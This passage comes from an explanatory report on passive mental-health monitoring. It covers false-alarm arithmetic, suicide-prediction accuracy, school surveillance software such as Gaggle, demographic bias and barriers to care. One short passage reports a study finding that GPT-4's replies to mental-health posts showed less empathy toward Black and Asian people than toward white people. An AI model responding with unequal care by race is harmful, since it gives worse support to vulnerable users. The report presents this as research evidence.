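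A device like this may work only if the wearer believes the signal, which makes consent a problem. Telling people in advance that the heartbeat is false could remove the benefit, but not telling them would be deception, which Zahrt and colleagues regard as unethical outside research. In their own study, an ethics board approved the false counts and the researchers explained them to participants at the end. A commercial product has no natural point for this explanation, and a user who discovered the deception would have reason to doubt the device's other readings too.

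The videos in Zahrt and colleagues' study are an alternative that doesn't mislead anyone. They taught people that beliefs about exercise can affect health, and encouraged them to count everyday activities such as housework as exercise. Compared with true counts alone, the videos led to better functioning in everyday tasks and steadier positive feelings, although mental health improved about as much in both groups. These results need the same caution as the study's other findings.

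Choosing a flattering description for accurate data is a harder case. "Alert and engaged" may be as fair a description of a skin conductance reading as "stressed", so a company that prefers it has not lied. Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could use these effects to help people. Garmin may already do something similar, if the Dutch researchers are right to suspect that it avoids telling people too often that they are stressed. But someone who agrees to let a watch measure their pulse has not agreed to let its maker influence how they interpret their feelings. An app could explain that the label is the company's choice, let users turn it off, and ask how they feel before showing them a score.

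## False alarms, missed cases and unequal errors

A mood test can flag someone who is well or miss someone who is ill. Researchers usually report how often a test makes each mistake, but a person who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how common the condition is as well as how good the test is, because when few people have it, even a good test produces mostly false alarms.

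### Why most alerts can be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch that tests for depression, and 500 of them (5%) are depressed. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the watch flags 400 of the 500 and misses 100. It also flags 1,900 (20%) of the 9,500 people who are not depressed. Only 400 of the 2,300 alerts are right, so the PPV is about 17%. The table compares this with the same test in a clinic and with a stricter test for a rare crisis.

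| Who wears the watch (10,000 people) | Sensitivity, specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public, 5% depressed | 80%, 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 100 | 17% |
| Clinic patients, 50% depressed | 80%, 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| General public, 0.1% in crisis | 80%, 95% | 8 | About 500 | 2 | Under 2% |

The absence of an alert is more reassuring where depression is rare. Among the general public, about 1% of the people the watch does not flag are depressed. In the clinic the figure is 20%, so a clinician who assumed that unflagged patients were not depressed would often be wrong.

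Doctors simplify this calculation with the positive likelihood ratio (LR+), which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of having the condition before an alert by LR+ gives the odds after it. For the depression test, LR+ is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so odds of 5 to 95 become 20 to 95, a probability of about 17%.

A sensitivity and specificity of 80% would be very good for this kind of tool. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves with the same spread, those figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.88. Müller and colleagues' location model reached only 0.57 in its large national test. Under the same assumption, that model could catch 55% of depressed people only by also flagging 45% of everyone else. Its PPV among the general public would be 6%, compared with 5% for picking people at random.

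How much a low PPV matters depends on what happens after an alert. With 1,900 false alarms for 400 correct alerts, each correct alert must do at least 4.75 times as much good as each false alarm does harm. A suggestion to try a breathing exercise could easily meet that standard. The crisis test produces more than 60 false alarms for each correct alert, so sending a police officer each time would be hard to justify.

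### Testing the same person every week

A watch tests its wearer repeatedly, which gives it more chances to be wrong. If it checked for depression every week with a specificity of 95%, and its errors were independent, a healthy wearer would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Even with a specificity of 99%, the chance would be 41%.

Mistakes tend to recur because whatever caused one is often still there the next week. A nurse who works nights will keep looking like someone with a disturbed routine. A watch would also keep misreading the students in the Dutch study whose stress scores tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

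If mistakes depended entirely on the person, 5% of healthy wearers would get a false alarm every week and the other 95% would never get one. The average would still be 2.6 false alarms per healthy wearer per year, the same as if mistakes were independent from week to week. Requiring two alerts in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% if mistakes were independent, but would leave it at 5% if they always affected the same people. Missed cases recur in the same way, so a depressed person with unusual habits could go undetected all year.

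In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024), participants spent about a week photographing their own faces, writing down how they felt and then seeing how a commercial program called Morphcast had classified their emotion. In interviews afterwards, they described mistakes that the program had made repeatedly. Software that compares people with their own past data can remove some recurring errors, but only once it has collected enough data from each person.

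### Error rates in suicide prediction

The largest body of evidence on errors concerns suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registers, so the results show what software can do with detailed medical histories, which contain much more information than a phone or watch has about a new user.

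In studies that followed a group of people over time, the models had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. Their PPV was 6%, assuming that 0.7% of the people would die by suicide within a year. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, sensitivity was 46%, specificity 95% and PPV 17%. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died had therefore been classed as low risk. Spittal and colleagues also calculated how the PPV would change in different populations for a model with an LR+ of 10, about the best of their pooled results:

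| Outcome within a year | How common it is | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The last two rows look useful, but clinicians most need predictions for the next few days or weeks, when fewer events happen. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even a model with an LR+ of 20 would have a PPV of only 30%.

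Some published figures look much better because of how researchers chose the participants. One study in the review compared people in Turkey who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers. Almost half of its 218 participants had made an attempt, and 84% of the model's flags were right. A study of 3.6 million records from American mental health services had a PPV of only 0.3% for suicide within 90 days, even though its model was better at separating cases from non-cases, with an LR+ of 11 against 6.2. Depression research often uses the same design as the Turkish study. In Lee and colleagues' review of digital measures, 73 of the 132 studies compared depressed people with a chosen comparison group. A PPV taken directly from such a study would be a poor guide to how a product on general sale performs.

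Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias. Another review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), is more favourable and identifies five models that performed well on data from outside the original study. The two reviews are compatible, since a model can rank people well and still have a low PPV when the outcome is rare.

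Self-injury without suicidal intent is more common among teenagers, which makes prediction easier. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, combined 12 studies with 33,366 participants and found an AUC of 0.83 for models that pool several algorithms. If the scores follow bell curves, such a model could have a sensitivity and specificity of about 75%. In a school where one student in ten self-injures, three out of four flags would still be wrong.

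### School software that scans students' writing

The best record of how these tools work outside the laboratory comes from American schools. Software monitors the school devices of almost half of the country's schoolchildren for signs of self-harm or suicide risk, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). The software analyses text and images instead of body signals, but it is still passive monitoring because students don't have to report anything.

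Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Its algorithm scans what students write or search for at any hour, whether on a school laptop or through a school account on their own device. When it finds signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to human reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. If the danger seems immediate, Gaggle phones school officials, and if nobody answers it may ask the police to check on the student.

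According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), its software analysed nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year, and people reviewed 8.7 million of them. Districts received 482,203 alerts, including 26,855 emergency phone calls. The reviewers dismissed about 94% of the items the software flagged, which would have been false alarms without human review. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six said they had a human review team.

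Schools still receive many false alarms after this review. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of these came from homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The software also wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's pictures and deleted them from the students' online storage, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

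A PPV of about a third is much higher than that of the suicide models in the general population, partly because Gaggle looks for many kinds of problem, most of them more common than suicide. Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But staff struggled with the workload. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use* reports that the superintendent apologised for not training them enough before the alerts began. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar program, and a lawsuit by current and former students over the monitoring was still under way in July 2026, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).

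In one year, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school they flagged about one in four, possibly because students there write more fiction. One student there was called in over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Staff defend such meetings, and a counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that an alert gave her a chance to get to know a student she might not have met.

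People who know a student may make fewer mistakes, because a friend who reports a worrying message usually knows whether it was a joke. *February Report 2026* (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026) classes 97.7% of this school year's reports to the state's service for safety concerns as valid, 1.6% as false and 0.7% as misuse. These figures aren't directly comparable with the one from Lawrence, because a report can be genuine even if the student turns out to be safe.

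Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25. At the general population rate that Spittal and colleagues use, about 600 of six million people would die by suicide in a year, and the rate among young children is lower. The claimed number of saved lives therefore exceeds the total number of suicides expected, although it may include prevented deaths from other causes. Researchers would need to compare similar schools without the software to estimate how many students would have died without the alerts. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence, and cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

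### What happens after an alert

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on who responds to it. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* describes a police visit to a girl's home, where her parents had to wake her so that officers could question her. Words from a poem she had written years earlier had triggered the alert. The officers realised within minutes that it was a false alarm, but her mother described the visit as traumatising.

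The most severe case Lurye reports began with an alert about a threat, not about mood. In 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee about her complexion, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. School officers arrested her that morning. According to her family, police strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

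In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these students may have been in danger, and hospital may have protected them. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Nobody can tell how many of the 72 hospitalisations were needed without knowing what happened to the students afterwards.

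*Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of parents who used MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media. The app's maker deliberately sets it to send alerts on weak evidence, so some concern slang or another person. No independent researchers have validated it. Of 290 parents who completed most of the survey, 73 (25%) did not report any concern about their child's risk after reading the alert, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Recruitment had already screened out other unconcerned parents, so the share of alerts that parents dismiss is probably higher than 25%.

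For 69 of the 217 parents who remained, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. This is the best evidence in favour of such tools, because children often hide suicidal thoughts from their parents. About three-quarters of the parents asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, which specialists recommend. While 62% thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child overall, about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. The researchers did not ask the children. Nearly a third of parents restricted the child's phone or device. Burke and colleagues worry that children may see this as a punishment and a reason to hide such thoughts in future.

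Even a correct alert can harm someone if it also reveals other private information. Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Screenshots in them may have already revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or questioning their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

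Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, because a school has no record of the alerts it should have received. Monitoring can also cause missed cases by changing what people write. A Vancouver counsellor said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". A girl in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. If students in distress do the same, the software will miss them, and they may also lose a source of help.

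Spittal and colleagues explain that hospital patients classed as high risk after self-harm typically get priority for intensive aftercare, so a model that wrongly classes someone as low risk may move that person down the queue. Detection also helps little if nobody is free to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor would.

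### Errors that differ between groups

An average error rate can hide much worse results for some groups. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools that predict depression risk*, examined a model that used phone sensor data. It rated some groups with more depression as lower risk than healthier groups. The researchers found that this happened because some behaviour predicted depression in certain demographic and income groups but not in others. More data of the same kind would not necessarily correct this, because the link between behaviour and mood differs between groups.

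Language shows a similar pattern. Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared Facebook posts by Black and white Americans of similar age and gender. More severely depressed white participants used words such as "I" and "me" more often, but there was no such link among Black participants. The same words had predicted new episodes of depression in the study of teenagers' typing described earlier, so an app that relied on them could miss many depressed Black teenagers. Models that predicted depression fairly well for white participants did poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on Black people's posts, so a more diverse training set would not have been enough to fix them.

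Voice tests can also make different errors for men and women. Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested software that looks for moderate to severe depression in short recordings of speech. It missed about 41% of the men with depression and 26% of the women, and wrongly flagged about 16% of the other men and 31% of the other women. An alert multiplied the odds of depression by about 3.7 for men and 2.4 for women (the positive likelihood ratio, or LR+), so if depression were equally common in both, an alert would be more likely to be correct for a man.

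Audits of software that reads emotions from faces have found biases in different directions. In studies that Howell and colleagues cite, one program rated Black faces as angrier than white ones, while another recognised some parts of Black people's expressions better. One study found worse results for people over 34, and software also tends to read the area around the eyes less accurately when people wear glasses. Each product therefore needs its own audit, and an updated version may need a new one.

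Tools that respond with a chatbot can add another inequality after detection. *Can AI Relate?* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) found that replies to mental health posts by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, showed less empathy towards Black and Asian people than towards white people.

Alerts can be less reliable for one group than for another even if the test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. If the 80% test from the earlier example worked equally well in two groups, but 5% of one and 15% of the other were depressed, the PPV would be 17% in the first and 41% in the second. A company could equalise the PPV by changing the threshold for one group, but it would then miss a larger share of depressed people in one group than in the other. It has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and users would need the figures for each group to judge that choice.

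*Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression*, a review of 29 publications on personalised tools, found that researchers seldom reported results by demographic group. Software also monitors some people more than others. O'Daffer and Bloss point out that students whose only computer comes from school are monitored more heavily than those who have their own. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, these students would set off more false alarms, because it reads more of what they write.

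### Clinicians and questionnaires also make mistakes

Supporters of passive monitoring can fairly reply that existing methods also miss people. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009) combined studies of general practitioners' unaided judgement and found a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of about 81%. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri and colleagues, 2021) found that a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% when checked against a detailed interview by a professional. The table applies these figures to the same 10,000 people, of whom 500 are depressed.

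| Method | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 425 | 1,425 | 23% |
| General practitioner's judgement | 250 | 1,805 | 12% |
| Invented watch test (80%, 80%) | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Location model with an AUC of 0.57 | 275 | 4,275 | 6% |

The watch test does better than general practitioners, but it is hypothetical, and the location model does much worse. The comparison is also unfair to doctors because depression is more common among people who choose to see one. If 20% of patients were depressed, about 40% of doctors' positive judgements would be right. Doctors can also ask more questions and change their minds at the next appointment.

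The comparison overstates the accuracy of sensors, because researchers usually test them against a questionnaire rather than an interview. Suppose the watch test agreed with the PHQ-9 80% of the time, both for people above the cut-off and for people below it, and that its mistakes were unrelated to the questionnaire's. Its sensitivity against an interview would be 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71, and its specificity would also be 0.71. The PPV among the general public would fall from 17% to 11%.

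Within treatment, sensors have to improve on the questionnaires that patients already fill in. They should also have to do better than a questionnaire for people who aren't already being asked about their symptoms, because an app that can monitor someone's sleep can also send them the PHQ-9. Supporters of wide monitoring often compare sensors with no test at all instead. The questionnaire's results would depend on how many people answer. If half did, it would find about 213 of the 500 depressed people, with about 710 false alarms. The invented watch test would find 400, with 1,900 false alarms. The questionnaire would find more depressed people than the location model if at least 65% of users answered.

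For suicide, Spittal and colleagues found that the models did no better than traditional risk scales, so the fact that clinicians also make mistakes is not a reason to prefer the software. Many clinical guidelines already advise against using those scales to decide who gets treatment. These guidelines recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever their predicted risk, and offering all of them effective aftercare.

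A depression tool could use sensors to decide who should fill in a questionnaire. If the 2,300 people flagged by the invented watch test then completed the PHQ-9, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, 340 of the 400 depressed people would score 10 or more, along with 285 of the 1,900 others. The PPV would rise from 17% to 54%, but missed cases would also rise, from 100 to 160.

People can also hide how they feel when asked. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a safeguard for this in Alongside, a wellness chatbot for students. When the software detects a possible risk in what a student types, the chatbot asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks about its severity, directs the student to a crisis line and notifies the school. If the student says no, a member of the clinical team reads the conversation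 within 24 hours to check whether it was a false alarm.

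## Whether monitoring reaches people kept from care by stigma or cost

Supporters of wide monitoring argue that it could reach people who never see a clinician because there are too few clinicians, treatment costs too much, or they are ashamed to ask for help. They also argue that people feel less shame in front of a machine. Good evidence supports the claims about shortage and cost, but a sensor does little about either problem. Shame does keep some people from care, and people do tell machines things they would hide from a person. However, the evidence that they do so comes from tools that ask questions, and passive monitoring doesn't ask any.

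### Where people drop out on the way to treatment

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World mental health today* (2025) that 9% of people with major depression worldwide receive minimally adequate treatment, defined as a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight therapy sessions. The share is 27% in high-income countries and below 3% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Among depressed people aged 15 to 19, it is below 5%. For psychosis, 71% of people in high-income countries receive mental health services, compared with 12% in low-income countries.

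Figures for any treatment are higher. SAMHSA (2026), the US government agency for mental health and substance use, reports that 50.9% of American adults with a mental illness had some treatment in 2025, while about 27 million had none.

*Care pathways for people with major depressive disorder* uses older WHO household surveys from 21 countries to show where people drop out of the care pathway. The surveys used a similar standard of adequate care but gave a higher overall figure than the 9% estimate.

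| What happened over a year | People out of every 100 with major depression |
|---|---|
| Felt no need for treatment | 43 |
| Felt a need but saw nobody | About 17 |
| Saw someone but did not get adequate care | About 23.5 |
| Got minimally adequate care | 16.5 |

Cost and shame are the usual explanations for the 17 who felt a need for care but saw nobody. Passive monitoring has more to offer the 43 who felt no need, because a sensor can record a change in someone who doesn't think anything is wrong. *Indirect Interventions* (2025), a review of ways to treat mental disorders, also reports that feeling no need for treatment is the most common reason people with a diagnosis give for not seeking it.

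Some of the 43 may have had mild symptoms and needed no treatment, while others may have played down their illness because of stigma. The surveys can't separate the two groups. Smartwatch users also tend to trust themselves over the watch when they are certain how they feel, so an alert may not persuade people who are sure they are well.

Suppose monitoring convinced a quarter of the 43 in every 100 who don't feel they need help that they do, which is a generous assumption. If they were then as likely to get adequate care as others who feel a need, about three more people in every 100 would get it. If nobody new came forward but services gave adequate care to 60% of the people who already see someone, instead of the present 41%, about eight more in every 100 would get it.

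### Too few clinicians

*Mental health atlas 2024* (2025), WHO's survey of national health systems in 144 countries, found just over one mental health worker of any kind per 100,000 people in low-income countries and about 67 in high-income countries.

Detecting more cases adds to these workers' load. The hypothetical watch test from the previous section would flag about 23,000 people in a population of 100,000 if 5% were depressed. In a low-income country, all of them would go to one worker, while in a high-income country each worker would get about 340. Requiring flagged people to first score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 would reduce the 340 to about 93.

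An app that gives advice without a clinician would avoid this bottleneck, and WHO's proposed remedies include better use of digital technology, along with self-help and training for community workers. But apps that give advice based on sensor data have had at most a small average effect on depression, and the people with the fewest clinicians also have the least access to the technology. Only 27% of people in low-income countries were online in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Surveys in high-income countries cited by WHO suggest that people with mental health conditions are more likely than others to lack access to digital services, partly because they are poorer.

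### Cost against shame

In surveys, people's reasons for going without care differ greatly from country to country. The table uses three such surveys: SAMHSA's; *Assessing Unmet Need for Mental Healthcare Among Adults in Germany* (Peitz, Vogelgesang and colleagues, 2026); and *Unmet Needs in Mental Health* (2026), a study of adults in the Kailali district of Nepal. The surveys asked different questions, so only large differences between their results mean much.

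| Reason | United States | Germany | Kailali, Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted or expected to handle it alone | 72.9% | 71.8% | Not available |
| Cost | 61.4% | 1.6% (problems with insurance) | 74.2% |
| What other people would think | Not among the five reasons published | 19.3% | 51% (seeming weak) |
| Finding care | 44.9% (didn't know how or where) | 16.9% (found no therapist) | Not available |
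| Time | 48.3% | 12.1% (travel or scheduling) | 50% (time off work) |

How often cost keeps people from care seems to depend heavily on how a country pays for it. In Germany, where health insurance is compulsory and covers mental health treatment, hardly anyone named insurance as the obstacle. But 57% of Germans who felt they needed help had not sought it in the past year, so many people don't seek care even when insurance covers it. In Nepal, cost was a major barrier for 38.4% of people, and fear of seeming weak for only 5.6%.

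Even cheap monitoring doesn't lower the price of therapy, so an American who avoids treatment because of cost will face the same price after an alert. Monitoring could help with cost only if the app replaced some of the treatment. An app could do more for the 44.9% of Americans who didn't know how or where to get help, by directing them to a service, but a link or leaflet can do that without monitoring.

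Estimates of how much stigma matters depend on how researchers classify the most common reason people give for going without care, which is wanting to deal with the problem alone. Peitz and colleagues count this separately from worry about what people would think, which puts stigma at about 19%. *Barriers to accessing psychotherapeutic care among young adults* (2025) treats "I thought I had to deal with my problems on my own" as stigma directed at oneself. By that definition, stigma affects more than 70% of Germans who go without care, though some of them may prefer to cope by themselves without feeling ashamed.

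*What Is the Impact of Mental Health-Related Stigma on Help-Seeking?* (Clement and colleagues, 2015) gives a broader estimate from a review of 144 studies. Stigma typically had a small to moderate association with seeking less help (a standardised difference of about 0.27), and it ranked fourth among the barriers people reported. The most common stigma-related worry was that others would find out.

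All of these surveys miss people who don't think they need care. *Prevalence of Mild to Moderate Mental Illness, Correlates of Treatment Patterns*, which uses 2021 American data, found that only 17.3% of untreated adults with mild or moderate mental illness felt an unmet need for treatment. The reasons in the table therefore come from a minority of untreated people, and a survey can't show how shame affects someone who has never considered asking for help.

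The strongest argument that monitoring could reach people kept from care by shame is that a watch gives feedback without anyone else knowing, which might suit the large group who want to manage alone. But private monitoring could also delay treatment if people with serious depression rely on an app that helps them little, or wrongly take the lack of an alert to mean they are well.

### Telling a machine

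The idea that people feel less shame in front of a machine draws heavily on an experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), *It's Only a Computer*. Volunteers answered health-screening questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some volunteers that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and made less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more strongly, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

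In a later study, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas and colleagues tested the interviewer on American soldiers returning from Afghanistan. The soldiers reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to it than on the army's official health form, which goes on their record, or on an anonymous version of the form. Anonymity therefore can't explain the whole difference. In a second, larger group of serving and former soldiers, the difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form was similar but fell just short of statistical significance.

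Other work suggests that talking about feelings matters more than who is listening. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Ho, Hancock and Miner had 98 people talk to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. People benefited more from talking about their feelings than about facts, and the benefit was about the same whichever partner they thought they had.

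These experiments are much stronger evidence for chatbots and questionnaires than for sensors, because the volunteers chose what to tell the machine, while passive monitoring collects information that people have not chosen to tell anyone. In the 2014 experiment, believing that a person was behind the screen made volunteers more guarded. A patient whose phone data go to a nurse's dashboard knows that a person will see the data, so the advantage of the machine may disappear in the clinic systems that have been tested most.

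### A chatbot that raised referrals

The best evidence that software can bring new people into care comes from the English health service. Its talking therapy services let people refer themselves, and some added a chatbot that collects their details. *Closing the Accessibility Gap to Mental Health Treatment with a Personalized Self-Referral Chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) compared services with and without the chatbot, using data on 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% in services with it and by 6% in the others. The increase was largest among minorities, at 29% for ethnic minorities and 179% for nonbinary people.

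If referrals to the services with the chatbot would otherwise have grown by 6% too, the chatbot raised them by about 8.5% (1.15 / 1.06). Few nonbinary people were referred to begin with, which made a large percentage increase easier to reach. The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so those that did may also have been trying harder to reach minorities in other ways. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that makes it. More referrals also mean longer waits unless a service has the staff to treat the extra patients.

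Feedback from 42,332 users helps explain the result. Some liked that no human was involved, and some said the chatbot had made them realise they needed treatment, so a tool can apparently help people who feel ashamed or don't think they need care. But the chatbot asks questions rather than collecting data passively, and it reaches only people who have already visited a therapy service's website.

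Passive monitoring has no comparable result. The trials of Cue, Companion, Vira and the Copenhagen systems did not measure whether untreated people started treatment, and most recruited people already in care. The nearest evidence is the survey of parents who used the phone-scanning app MMGuardian. Some of them learned from an alert that their child might be at risk, but the survey had no comparison group.

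A proper test would randomly offer monitoring to some people outside care and compare how many in each group start treatment. If 10% would start within six months anyway and monitoring raised this to 13%, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That sample is large for a university study but small for a company with millions of users.

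### Who takes part and who stays

A tool can reach only people who can use it and keep using it. Brighten, a pair of American trials run entirely over smartphones, recruited 2,193 people with depressive symptoms through online advertisements in 2014 and 2016. The trials gave each participant one of three apps for 12 weeks and sent them regular questionnaires. According to a new analysis of the data, *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025), about half of the participants never completed a questionnaire after joining, and the rest completed about 40% of them on average.

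| Group | Never completed a questionnaire after joining |
|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 66% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 45% |
| Income below $20,000 | 58% |
| Income of $60,000 to $80,000 | 38% |
| First trial (2014) | 34% |
| Second trial (2016) | 68% |

The people supporters most want to reach thus seem to leave soonest, though something about the second trial, such as its recruitment, may explain much of the ethnic gap. That trial deliberately recruited more Hispanic participants and lost twice the share of participants that the first did. Hispanic participants left at about the same rate as that trial's participants overall. People who left immediately were also slightly more depressed at the start, by half a point on the PHQ-9.

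Among those who continued, people whose depression improved by at least five points were about 22% less likely to stop at any given time. Anyone judging an app by the records of its long-term users will therefore see too many people who got better. Hamitouche and colleagues can't tell whether improvement kept people answering or whether something else, such as a more settled life, led to both.

Passive sensing takes less effort than filling in questionnaires, so it might keep more people enrolled. In the Cue trial, only ten of 135 patients dropped out over 16 weeks, and the typical patient's phone supplied data for 99% of the time. However, patients could earn $350 in gift cards for completing questionnaires, and staff emailed them when data stopped arriving, neither of which happens with an ordinary app. *Nomophobia, Psychopathology, and Smartphone-Inferred Behaviors in Youth With Depression*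 (Zhang, Camargo and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with 41 depressed people aged 16 to 25 in Melbourne. The study also paid participants, but only 27 supplied enough location and screen data for at least half of the eight weeks.

Phone requirements narrow the group further. Cue's patients needed an iPhone, while the Melbourne researchers collected phone data only from Android devices. A service that supports both may also collect different data from each.

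The trials also excluded many of the people whose lives supporters hope monitoring will save. Frank and colleagues excluded patients who were psychotic or actively suicidal, and anyone who had ever had schizophrenia or currently had an alcohol, drug or eating disorder. They measured depression with the PHQ-8, which doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts, because staff running the study remotely could not have responded quickly enough to such reports. Zhang and colleagues excluded people at high risk of suicide, people with active mania or psychosis, and people who could not communicate well enough in English.

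Researchers had good reason to protect participants with these exclusions, but as a result the findings provide little evidence about how a suicidal person would respond to an automated message. If a research team with 135 patients could not respond fast enough to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, a company monitoring a million users would need a large round-the-clock service to do so.

### How people feel about being monitored

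People often say they dislike the idea of software inferring their emotions. Andalibi and Buss (2020), in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, interviewed 13 American adults, many of whom found the idea invasive and scary. One compared emotional data to "therapist notes". Participants expected to post less, write more vaguely or leave a platform that did this. If people do so, monitoring will lose the signals it depends on, as it did when students found ways around school monitoring.

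The sample was small, and the researchers did not intend it to represent the public. They also cite a British survey by McStay in which 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, 30.6% were comfortable if the data were anonymous, and 8.2% were comfortable even if the results were linked to them. A mood monitor has to link results to a person to help them. But the survey asked about emotion recognition in general, and people may accept it in a treatment they have chosen even if they would refuse it from an advertiser.

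Nicholas and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Data Type and Recipient*, surveyed about 200 people on sharing passively collected phone data for mental health. Respondents were more comfortable sharing information on sleep, mood and physical activity than communication logs, location or social activity. They would also rather share data with their doctor than with a family member or an electronic health record. Location and social activity are among the most common inputs to depression models, so a tool limited to data people are comfortable sharing would lose some of these inputs.

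Surveys of people who have used monitoring tend to cover those who agreed to it. In the Melbourne study, participants who most disliked losing the convenience of their phones were more comfortable with the sensing app (a correlation of 0.37) and with its individual sensors (0.40). Zhang and colleagues suggest that people attached to their phones may worry less about being sensed. They tested 48 such links and accepted that up to a fifth of their positive findings could be false, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, the people most willing to be monitored are not necessarily those who need it most.

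### A label from a device

Critics argue that monitoring could create a new stigma. A watch could give someone who has never seen a psychiatrist a label such as "at risk of depression", and a parent or employer might see it.

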